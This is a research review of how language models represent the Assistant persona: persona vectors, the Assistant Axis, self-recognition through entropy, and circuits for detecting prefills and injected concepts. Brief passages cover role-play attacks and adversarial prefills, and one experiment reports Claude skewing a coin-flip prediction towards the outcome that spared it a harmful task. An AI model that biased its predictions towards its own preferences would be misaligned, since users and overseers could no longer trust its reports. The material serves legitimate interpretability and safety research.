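Marks and colleagues say that pretraining teaches a distribution over personas and that post-training updates this distribution, treating each training example as evidence. Read literally, this is Bayes' rule. Let $p_k$ be the weight the model gives to character $k$ as the speaker of the Assistant's lines, and let $q_k(y\mid x)$ be the probability that this character would answer $x$ with $y$. The model's own probability for the answer is the weighted average $\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_k p_k\,q_k(y\mid x)$. After training on the answer, the weight of character $k$ becomes

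$$p(k\mid y)=\frac{p_k\,q_k(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it then gave 38 as the number of US states. Some invented numbers illustrate how this could happen. The model starts with a weight of 1% on a nineteenth-century speaker, who would use the archaic name half the time, and 99% on a modern speaker, who would use it 2% of the time. One training example raises the nineteenth-century speaker's weight to 20%, and two raise it to 86%. That speaker would believe there were 38 states, so the model could give that number even though no training example mentions it.

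The persona selection model allows for new abilities. For example, no character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools. Marks and colleagues say the network learns that the Assistant knows this syntax. This makes the view hard to refute, since one could describe almost any new ability, including self-monitoring, as something the character has learned.

They also leave open whether the character explains everything the system does. Suppose a base model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The user would see the same denial in both cases, but if the network switches, neither character is lying, and the switching mechanism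 isn't part of either character.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that post-training affects more than the Assistant's lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that offered a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. When the model continued the message, it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it usually favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model stayed near even odds. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect other text the model writes, though they also consider explanations in which the network has preferences of its own.

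### Persona vectors across the training stages

A persona vector is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one trait. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding these vectors in post-trained models, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to base models. Since base models don't reliably follow instructions, the prompts describe a character called Alex and ask what Alex would do in situations such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet. For the trait "evil", some prompts describe an Alex who "operates with intent to cause harm", and contrasting prompts describe a harmless Alex.

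The model writes continuations of both kinds, and a second language model scores them. The researchers keep the coherent continuations that show the intended behaviour. For each kind, they average the activations at one layer over the generated tokens. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages.

Activations vary a lot in size over pretraining, so the researchers scale the steering vector to a fixed fraction of the residual stream's average norm in the model being steered. They measure the effect as the rise in the trait's score on neutral prompts.

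Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this to 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Working vectors first appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The four traits developed at different rates. The effect of the evil vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

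Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the models after SFT, DPO and RLVR, although later vectors had more effect on the final model. The directions changed considerably during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of more than 70 degrees. That is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but calling them "the same direction" would overstate the similarity.

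The training stages changed how strongly the vectors worked. SFT weakened steering only for impoliteness, plausibly because its example answers are polite. DPO weakened steering towards evil and sycophancy, and RLVR reduced the effects only slightly further. Steering towards evil appeared to work better after SFT than before. The prompt format may explain this, because the base model continued stories about Alex while the later models answered in a chat. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest instead that vectors are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, which is a less likely cause here because all the vectors in this comparison came from the base model.

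Steering toward a trait can have a weaker effect without the model showing less of that trait. Sycophantic agreement, as measured by Blank and colleagues, rose at DPO, the stage where sycophancy steering lost strength. Both results can be right because the tests differ. The steering score also subtracts the unsteered model's score, which leaves less room for an increase if the model is already sycophantic.

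The results mostly held up on Apertus-8B, a separate open model, except that evil vectors from earlier than 13 trillion tokens into its pretraining had almost no effect on the post-trained version. Some directions therefore lose their influence during post-training.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured persona effects from behaviour alone. They told models to answer as a particular kind of person, changed one attribute of that person, such as tolerance for risk, and recorded how far the log-odds between two possible answers shifted. They tested 57 attributes in three kinds of task, or 171 combinations. In Olmo 3, SFT amplified the effect in 157 of these combinations, but the effect of changing the persona's gender shrank in all three tasks.

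SFT therefore did more than scale every effect by the same factor. Zhou and colleagues tried to predict the effects after each stage by multiplying all the earlier ones by a single number. For the step from the base model to SFT, this left 97% of the error they would have made by assuming no change. For the step from SFT to DPO, it left only 27%, although the two stages changed the effects by similar amounts overall. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 showed a weaker version of the same pattern. DPO thus comes closer to scaling all the effects equally, while SFT changes which attributes matter. But these effects concern how well a model plays other people, and the Assistant could change differently.

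### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant's place among a model's other characters. They had three post-trained models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five different prompts for each role. They averaged the activations to get vectors for each role, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most.

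The leading direction was similar in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and evaluators and consultants were at the other. The default Assistant was near the consultants' end, but closer to the middle on the other leading directions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more simply, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average activation across the roles. This gave a direction similar to the leading one.

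Steering a model away from the Assistant made it more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as an economist and asked about its origins, Qwen 3 32B normally named Alibaba as its developer, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Preventing activations from falling below a typical value on the axis reduced harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60%, with no loss on benchmarks.

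Lu and colleagues tested what the axis meant before post-training by extracting it from post-trained models and using it to steer the corresponding base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, their completions featured more speakers who were therapists and consultants and fewer who had a religious purpose. When describing their own traits, the speakers more often called themselves friendly or helpful.

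Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly inherits its association with helpful human characters from pretraining and gains other associations, including being an AI, during post-training. Pretraining therefore supplies much of the Assistant's manner.

They also found that some conversations moved models away from the Assistant without any steering. Coding questions kept models close to the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own workings pushed them away. This complicates tests of self-monitoring, because the character that answers a question about inner states may differ somewhat from the one that answers a question about code.

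### Old directions and new circuits

Training can change how later layers respond to a direction even when the direction itself stays in place, so the early presence of these directions doesn't mean that post-training builds nothing. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a clear example in Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning text. They studied backtracking, in which a model writes "Wait" and tries another approach.

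Ward and colleagues ran the same reasoning texts through a base model and a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. For each model, they computed a direction from activations shortly before the backtracking began. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model reliably made it backtrack, but neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction also didn't directly raise the probability of "wait", so the fine-tuned model must have learned to respond to it in a new way. The study covered only one pair of models, and the direction was often active when no backtracking followed, so it is at most part of the mechanism. Even so, the result shows that a behavior that appears after fine-tuning can depend partly on a representation the base model already had.

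Persona vectors, by contrast, do steer base models. But there they represent Alex, or whoever else is speaking, and a representation of Alex's cruelty becomes a self-representation only if the network uses it for its own character. Four traits also don't amount to a self, because a model could have vectors for all of them without representing its own errors, changes to its activations, or which text it wrote.

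Marks and colleagues do report signs that post-training adds new representations. In one earlier comparison of a base model with its post-trained version, fewer than 1% of learned features were specific to the post-trained version. Such features often concern refusals, false information and questions about the model's emotions, where one would expect a self-representation to appear. Marks and colleagues also warn that researchers may find features inherited from pretraining easier to interpret, which would make post-training appear to reuse more of them than it does.

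A more direct test is to put a chosen character into the pretraining data. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of pretraining documents. Their main models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. These models all then went through the same SFT on answers written in that character's voice.

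Models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. Models trained on them only near the end of pretraining showed no such improvement. Most of the advantage disappeared when SFT used ordinary answers. According to Minder and colleagues, SFT has to connect the Assistant to the character from pretraining, a step they call "persona binding."

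In another experiment, the researchers removed every SFT example that cited particular articles of the written values. The model with the reflections still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never cited them. Something from pretraining had therefore carried over into the first model's behaviour as the Assistant.

They conclude that post-training can choose a persona but can't install values the model never learned in pretraining. Their experiments don't support a conclusion that strong, because the only post-training they used was SFT on about 300,000 short conversations. Preference training or RL might install such values, and nobody knows whether the binding would survive RL.

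### What the view predicts for each objective

The strictest version of the view holds that post-training changes only the weights $p_k$, not the characters themselves. Marks and colleagues think this is probably too strict, but it gives definite predictions. If the weights come from logits, as the answer probabilities did in the three-answer example, differentiating each objective shows how training changes character $k$'s logit. Here $R_k$ is the average reward for that character's answers and $\bar R$ is the average over all characters.

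| Objective | Push on character $k$ |
|---|---|
| SFT on answer $y$ | $p(k\mid y)-p_k$ |
| DPO on a pair | $\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,[\,p(k\mid y_c)-p(k\mid y_r)\,]$ |
| RL, expected | $p_k\,(R_k-\bar R)$ |

SFT should favour any character that would plausibly have written the example answers, even a rare one. Suppose a character has a weight of 0.001, but an answer is typical enough of it that $p(k\mid y)$ is 0.5. The SFT push is then 0.499, while the expected RL push can't exceed 0.001 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Off-policy SFT can therefore bring in a character that the model almost never plays, whereas RL mostly shifts weight among those it already plays often. SFT on the model's own rewarded answers would behave more like RL.

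On this view, DPO should shift the model towards the traits that distinguish the chosen answer's author from the rejected answer's, and whatever the two answers have in common should have no effect. Reversing the labels should reverse the shift. The sycophancy experiments fit this well, since the outcome depended on how much more often one teacher gave in to objections than the other. The view doesn't obviously explain why a single multiplier describes DPO's effect on role-play so well.

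Developers can also use this contrast to create a character deliberately. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three finished models eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic and malicious ones. For DPO, the chosen answers came from a teacher playing the persona and the rejected answers from the model in its default character. They then ran SFT on the model's own descriptions of its new character and its conversations with itself. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of which traits they preferred to express rose from 0.44 to 0.87. This shows that a fairly small amount of training can replace the default character. But all eleven personas are familiar types, so the training may not have built anything new, and the results don't separate the effects of DPO and SFT.

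In RLVR, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a character should gain weight only if it helps the model answer correctly. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, derive this for styles of answering. If style $k$ starts with weight $p_k$ and is right with probability $\mu_k$, its weight after ideal training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is proportional to

$$p_k\,\big[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu_k\big]$$

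If two equally common styles succeed on 90% and 30% of attempts at a problem, their weights approach 75% and 25% as the penalty shrinks towards zero. RLVR should therefore remove a style only if it almost never works.

Oh and colleagues also trained copies of one checkpoint on mathematics problems, using either SFT on reference answers or RLVR. They tested the trained models on harder problems under 16 personas and measured role-playing separately.

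| Model | Accuracy with worst persona (%) | Accuracy with best persona (%) | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 28.6 | 46.0 | 3.19 |
| SFT | 30.3 | 37.2 | 2.53 |
| RLVR | 34.0 | 49.6 | 3.06 |

RLVR narrowed the gap between personas slightly and made role-play slightly worse. SFT narrowed the gap more, but mainly by lowering the best score, and it damaged role-play much more. This fits the prediction that RLVR disturbs the characters less. However, the SFT answers were off-policy, so the difference may not come from the training loss.

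The strict version has more trouble explaining the results of concept injection. A shift towards a character that readily claims inner experiences should raise both hits and false positives, but DPO on Olmo lowered false positives while leaving a moderate number of hits. The injected vector might change which character answers, in which case the weighting of characters could still explain the result. Otherwise, preference training must have changed something besides the choice of character.

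## The view that models learn to recognise themselves by acting

A third view starts from the difference between predicting text and producing it. In pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the next token, but the document supplies the actual one, so the model's predictions never become its input. Pretraining therefore gives it no reason to distinguish its own text from anyone else's. When an assistant writes a response, each token it produces is added to its input and affects what it has to predict next.

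In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) propose that post-training moves a network from simulating the Assistant towards "enaction", in which it uses the fact that its own internal states determine what the Assistant will write. On the persona selection view, by contrast, the Assistant is the character with the most weight, and the network has no special relationship to it. A model that enacts the Assistant should recognise when the preceding text is its own and settle on a topic before it starts writing. It should also be more certain of its next token while acting, because random sampling can disrupt a plan.

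### Mistaking a guess for evidence

An older, formal version of the argument appears in *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021). Suppose a model learns to predict an expert's actions and then imitates the expert by sampling from those predictions. This imitation can go wrong if the expert knew something the model can't see.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box opened and $o$ what is found inside. The model is trained on records of $a$ and $o$, but not $\theta$. It predicts the expert's behaviour and its results perfectly. It gives each box a probability of one half at first, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly gives a probability of one to the prize being there.

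Now suppose the model chooses. It has no information about where the prize is, so it samples box 1 with probability one half. If it picks box 1 and treats this choice as it treated the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being there, although its actual chance of winning is one half. It would have made the same error if it had picked box 2.

The mistake is in one factor of Bayes' rule. The first expression below treats the action as evidence, and the second treats it as an intervention, written $do(a)$.

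$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ makes the choice of box evidence about where the prize is. This is correct if an informed expert chose the box, but not if the model guessed. Without this factor, the model learns nothing from its own choice but can still learn from the result.

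A model that counts its own choices as evidence can remain wrong even after seeing their results. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model samples machine 3 first and wins nothing, the probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If the model also counts its own choice as evidence, the probability rises to 33%. In two of their three simulated runs, a model that made this mistake settled on a wrong machine.

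For a language model, $\theta$ is whatever the writer knew or intended but didn't write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and happens to sample "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model generates later tokens as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues note that the error is small when the rest of the context already reveals the hidden information. SFT on other people's answers has much the same structure as the boxes example, because the writers may have known or looked up things that the model can't.

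Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to let the model act, have an expert show what they would have done at the same point, and train the model on the expert's choice. Douglas and colleagues show that training the model repeatedly on its own actions and their results can work without an expert. They also illustrate a related error about the model's own future actions with a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses.

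Among winners who played at random, only a third started with a diamond, because most players who did so made a mistake later. A model trained to copy these winners will usually start with a heart, although it would have played perfectly after a diamond. Repeatedly training the model on its own winning games corrects this, raising the share of games that start with a diamond from one third to one half, then two thirds, then four fifths.

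These results give an acting model a reason to treat its own tokens differently, which requires knowing which tokens are its own. In a chat, however, the markers at the start of each turn already show this, unless someone has edited the Assistant's turns. The argument also doesn't obviously predict that a model will be more certain after reading its own text, since certainty in the example with the boxes is a sign that the model has made the mistake.

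### Entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey measure certainty by the entropy of the next-token distribution, $H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.69 nats when two tokens each have probability 0.5.

When Llama 3.1 70B Instruct wrote the Assistant's side of a conversation, its median entropy was 0.02 nats, compared with 1.74 when it read ordinary web pages. Much of that difference could come from the chat format or from the web pages being harder to predict. So G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models from different developers, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answer the same 20 questions. Each model then read all five sets of answers, and every model had its lowest average entropy on its own. Differences in how predictably the models write can't explain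 this, because an unusually predictable set of answers would lower every reader's entropy. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had nearly equal entropy on all five sets.

Llama's entropy was also lowest on its own answers when they appeared in the user's turn or without chat formatting, though the gap was smaller, so the effect does not depend entirely on the Assistant's turn. Each of the five models also had its lowest entropy on its own text when all were told to be pirates, or all scientists, instead of the default Assistant. On its own text, Llama's entropy was lower when it read in the same persona it had written in, and lowest when that persona was the default Assistant.

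Models of about 2 billion parameters had roughly the same entropy on their own text as on other models' text, or slightly higher. The gap grew with each size class and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters. Each class had only two or three models, so the overall trend is more certain than its exact shape.

G. and Lindsey then compared the training stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They showed each checkpoint its own answers and those of the five other models.

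| Checkpoint | Entropy on own text, in the Assistant's turn | Entropy on own text, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base | about the same as on others' text | about the same |
| SFT | lower | higher |
| DPO | lower | lower |
| RLVR | lower, with a wider gap | lower, with the gap widening most here |

SFT produces the effect only in the Assistant's turn. DPO extends it to the user's turn and to unformatted text, and RLVR modestly widens it everywhere.

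The stages differ in data and learning rate, as usual, but the comparison is also weakened because each checkpoint reads its own answers, so both the reader and the text change from row to row. If RLVR made the model's answers more uniform, the gap could widen without any improvement in recognition. Having each checkpoint also read the previous checkpoint's answers would help separate changes in the reader from changes in the text.

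### How surprise changes certainty

Part of the entropy gap might arise because a model finds its own text less surprising than other text. The surprise of a token is $S=-\log P(\text{token})$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave the token just before reading it. When a model samples from its own distribution, the average surprise equals the entropy $H$. Another writer's tokens will usually have a higher average surprise. A model that becomes more certain after unsurprising tokens would therefore tend to be more certain on its own text.

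Base models already behave somewhat like this. When G. and Lindsey sampled from the Llama base model at low temperature, which favours likely tokens, its entropy fell as the text went on. Its entropy rose at high temperature and stayed roughly flat at the standard temperature.

They then tested the effect one token at a time. They took a fixed context, added a single token chosen from anywhere between the model's most and least likely options, and recorded the new entropy $H'$. The relative change was close to a straight line:

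$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

The slope $a$ was similar for the base model on web text and for the post-trained model both on web text and in a chat. The intercept $\beta$ was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in the chat. The negative intercept means that, in a chat, the model becomes more certain even after reading a token that is exactly as surprising as expected. For example, with the invented values $a=0.5$ and $\beta=-0.3$, if the entropy is 1 nat and the next token's surprise is also 1 nat, the entropy falls to 0.7 nats. It stays at 1 nat only if the token's surprise is 1.6 nats.

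However, the negative intercept may have an ordinary cause. All the chat trials tested the first token of an answer, which often determines much of what follows. The web trials had no such starting point. The chat result would be stronger evidence if it also held in the middle of answers.

G. and Lindsey tested whether the network represents surprise internally. They grouped activations by how surprising the token just read was, then averaged each group. Steering towards the high-surprise averages raised the output entropy, and steering towards the low-surprise ones lowered it. They found a similar set of averages for the entropy of the upcoming prediction, but steering along those had almost no effect. Moving across their full range of 0.93 nats changed the actual entropy in a chat by only 0.04 nats.

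The representation of surprise fits the functional definition of a self-representation, because it compares the input with the model's own prediction and affects what the model does. It needn't include any information about who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey found a stronger hint of such information in a control that kept the model and the chat format fixed but replaced the Assistant's turns with another model's. The directions that encoded surprise and entropy in the replacement turns were nearly perpendicular to those for the model's own turns. But the replacement turns came from a model with 3 billion parameters, so they probably differed in quality as well as authorship.

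### Plans and prefills

G. and Lindsey also tested whether models commit to a topic in advance. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". For every request, the post-trained Llama wrote about fewer topics than the base model and chose its most common topic more often.

They then used prefills, which are words that someone else places at the start of the Assistant's answer. They asked the model to describe haggis, took the first few words of its answer ("Haggis is"), and put them at the start of its answer to the open-ended request about food. The post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open-ended request than when the same words followed the request about haggis. This held for all eight topics. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because naming a food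 narrows down an otherwise open question. The words were the model's own in both cases, so an unfamiliar style can't explain the rise in entropy.

The model can sometimes report a prefill if asked. G. and Lindsey told Llama 3.1 70B Instruct that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer, and asked it to say at the end whether they had. They then altered the model's cache, which stores keys and values for every token the model has read. Later tokens draw on earlier ones through these keys and values. The researchers overwrote the entries for the user's request with entries from a different request, so that they could change what the model drew on without changing the text or its answer.

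The model reliably detected short prefills for five of the eight topics, assigning the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the cached open-ended request with the specific one that matched the prefill, the probability fell below 0.01 for four of these topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. When there was no prefill, replacing the open-ended request with a specific one made the model report a prefill for all eight topics, although the timing of the change mattered for some.

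The intervention worked even when it came after the whole answer, just before the model began to analyse it. The model therefore makes the comparison when it gives its verdict and doesn't have to store the result while writing. G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the change into a part along their surprise and entropy directions and a remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the whole effect. They conclude that explicit detection uses a different mechanism from the one that links surprise to entropy. The result is clear, though the test covers only the directions they had found.

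They describe the cached entries as storing the model's intention. A simpler reading is that the entries store the request. If the cached request is to describe haggis and the answer is about pizza, comparing the two is enough to suggest that something is wrong, without any record of what the model had planned.

An experiment by Lindsey on Claude Opus 4.1 is better evidence of something like an intention. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and prefilled its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. It more often accepted the word as intended if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while it was reading the sentence. Injecting a random concept, or the right concept after the prefill, did not have this effect. The text was identical in every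 case, so the answer must have depended partly on the model's earlier internal state. The effect was strongest at a layer slightly past the middle of the network, whereas detection of injected thoughts worked best about two thirds of the way through, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

In more recent models, too, noticing a prefill is separate from resisting it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found almost no correlation across eight models between how well a model identified prefilled text and how often it returned to its usual answer. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. Training a model to disown prefilled text may also have only a narrow effect. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report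 Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) used SFT, DPO and GRPO to make every model with at least 8 billion parameters better at this, but none of the gains carried over to a differently worded question.

### Claims of authorship

A model can also judge whether it wrote a text shown outside the conversation in which it was written. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) tested this with summaries and continuations of existing texts, showing the model one text at a time and asking whether it was the author. The model gave a higher probability of "yes" to its own text than to the matching human text in 57%, 61%, 52% and 66% of cases on four datasets. All but the 52% result were reliably above chance. The base model scored between 48% and 50% on its own text.

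The model's answers were only weakly related to how predictable it found the text, with correlations never exceeding 0.16. This counts against familiarity, the obvious explanation given that a model usually finds its own text more predictable. The model would mostly have done better by relying on predictability alone.

Ackerman and Panickssery compared the model's activations on different texts to find what its answers did depend on. They took its average activations on texts it had correctly claimed, subtracted the average on texts it had correctly disowned, and removed components related to the form of the answer, such as "yes" versus "no". Adding the resulting vector to the middle layers made the model claim authorship of every text, and subtracting it made the model disown every text. Adding the vector at the best layer had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, so it doesn't simply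 make the model more likely to agree.

The network also appears to use this direction without any steering. Removing it from the activations cut the rate of authorship claims from about 50% to under 30%, while the same removal had no effect on the base model. In another test, the researchers "colored" the text being judged by adding the vector only to its tokens, not at the answer position. The model then tended to claim that text, even when it had to choose between two texts, which suggests that the vector affects how the model reads the text as well as what it answers.

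Ackerman and Panickssery link the vector to a concept of "self", but it may be closer to a concept of how chat assistants write. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other end were unpleasant or technical. When all the texts had the same length, the model lost most or all of its ability to tell its own writing from that of other chat models. Early layers of the base model responded more strongly to the chat model's text than to human text, although this difference was not reflected in the base model's answers. Post-training seems to have connected information already present in the base model to a judgement about authorship.

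*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) extended the test to personas. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. It then judged every summary while playing each of those personas and as the default Assistant. As the Assistant, it claimed the Assistant's summaries as its own with a probability of about 0.85, the librarian's with 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05. It claimed well-known passages, such as lines of Shakespeare, with a probability near zero even though its entropy on them was very low, so low entropy is not enough to make the model claim a text.

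The Assistant claimed to have written a text less often the more its entropy on that text exceeded the entropy of the persona who had written it (a correlation of −0.81). The professor and librarian personas followed a similar rule. Comparison with the real author did not predict the claims of the personas furthest from the Assistant in activation space. Their claims depended more on how far their entropy on a text fell below the Assistant's, whoever had written it.

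G. interprets this as an implicit likelihood ratio. Let $q_e(x)$ be the probability of text $x$ under persona $e$ and $q_{\text{Asst}}(x)$ its probability under the Assistant. If the only possible authors are these two, and each is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{me}\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log q_e(x)-\log q_{\text{Asst}}(x)\big)$$

Suppose a dragon's summary has a log-probability of −64 under the Assistant, −60 under the pirate and −50 under the dragon (all invented numbers). A pirate that compares itself only with the Assistant gives a probability of $\sigma(4)$, or 98%, that it wrote the summary, and wrongly claims it. The probability would be close to zero if it compared itself with the dragon instead. In practice, the pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

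The Assistant seems to have a special role as the reference. G. tried 22 other personas in its place, and the Assistant ranked among the best three of the 23 for seven of the eight most distant judges. This is possibly because the network represents every persona as a shift away from the Assistant, which would make the Assistant the one alternative always available for comparison. That explanation would fit with the Assistant Axis, but G. did not test it.

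The evidence for the likelihood ratio is correlational, as G. acknowledges, and it rests on average entropies instead of likelihoods. One rule used low entropy for nearby judges and the comparison to the Assistant for distant ones. It had a correlation of 0.47 with the claims of judges left out of the fitting, which leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained.

G. found that steering along an entropy direction changes the Assistant's claims of authorship, but this doesn't test the ratio either. Strong steering one way made the model claim almost every summary as its own, and strong steering the other way made it deny writing almost every summary, regardless of whether the model or a human wrote it. This mostly shows a change in how readily the model claims text. The result is also in slight tension with the earlier finding that explicit prefill detection bypasses the entropy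 and surprise directions. The two tasks may use different mechanisms, even though both require the model to identify its own text.

### Recognition without on-policy training

The Olmo results count against the strong form of this view, which holds that a model must train on its own outputs before it can recognise them. The entropy gap appears at SFT and extends beyond the Assistant's turn at DPO, although other models wrote essentially all the answers in both stages. Ackerman and Panickssery suggested that their chat model learned its style from exposure to its own outputs during post-training. Such exposure may help, but the entropy effect can arise without it.

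G. and Lindsey call this surprising and suggest that other features of post-training may matter more. One is that developers select the answers for quality, whereas pretraining text is largely unselected. Another is that post-training updates the model only on the Assistant's turns, which could make it more confident on those turns regardless of who wrote the examples.

That confidence could then reinforce itself. A more confident model samples more tokens that it finds unsurprising. Reading those tokens back lowers its entropy further, through a mechanism that already exists in the base model, so the next tokens are less surprising still. The linear relation explains why entropy would fall more on the model's own text. The average surprise on that text equals the entropy, so the first term averages zero and only the negative intercept remains. On another model's text, the first term is usually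 positive and offsets some of the fall. The gap could therefore arise without any internal representation of authorship.

This explanation fits the SFT result well, since SFT produced the effect only in the Assistant's turn. It explains less well why DPO extended the effect to text outside that turn. G. and Lindsey suggest that rewarding preferred answers instead of predictive accuracy may help the recognition generalise. Olmo also begins to distinguish injected concepts from control trials at the DPO stage, but the two tests measure very different things, so the shared timing is weak evidence of a common cause.

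The results also don't rule out a contribution from on-policy training. RLVR widened the gap, and G. and Lindsey say that on-policy RL could still produce a qualitatively different kind of recognition. The formal argument suggests that a model that treats its own words as actions should rely less on its own guess than on the same statement from an informed source. Entropy doesn't measure this difference, but researchers could test for it by placing one unsupported claim, such as the name of a paper's author, either in the Assistant's earlier turn or in a document supplied by the user. They could then compare how much later answers depend on the claim in each position, before and after RL.

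## Does preference training build a detector or change when the model says yes?

In the Olmo 3.1 training runs, models trained with contrastive losses claimed to detect an injection more often when there was one than when there wasn't, while models trained to imitate the same answers did not. Contrastive training might build a detector, meaning circuitry that carries information about the injection to the yes-or-no answer. Or that information might already reach the answer before training, and training might only change how much of it the model needs to say yes. A new detector would support the view that contrastive training creates self-monitoring. A changed threshold fits more easily with the view that post-training adjusts a character, since characters differ in how readily they affirm strange things about themselves.

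### The circuit in Gemma 3 27B

The best evidence for a detector is a circuit that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes in Google's post-trained Gemma 3 27B. Macar and colleagues injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 and looked for later components that affected the answer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which processes each token position separately. The researchers replaced the output of one part at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer, while replacing attention outputs had little effect.

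They then used transcoders to split the MLP outputs into features, and ranked these by how strongly each pushed the answer towards "No". They call the top 200 candidates "gates". In ordinary text, the highest-ranked gate responds just before an emphatic no, as in "a resounding NO". It is most active when there is no injection. Its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the vector is added or subtracted, so a plot of activity against strength looks like an upside-down V.

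Ablating a gate means resetting it to its value without an injection, so that it promotes "No" again. Doing this to the top gates cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers instead gave the gates their injection values in runs without an injection, the model claimed a detection up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no measurable effect. An injection therefore seems to make the model say "Yes" mainly by switching off a default "No".

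A single transcoder feature can't turn injection strength into an upside-down V, so earlier features must contribute to that response. Macar and colleagues call these "evidence carriers". Each becomes more active as the injection grows in the carrier's preferred direction, which reduces the gates' activity. Some carriers relate to the injected concept, such as one for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections or informal changes of topic.

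There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection, and each contributes very little. The researchers had to reset about 441,000 to reduce detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Resetting the carriers that feed the top gate roughly doubled its activity at injection strength 4, which confirms that they normally suppress it.

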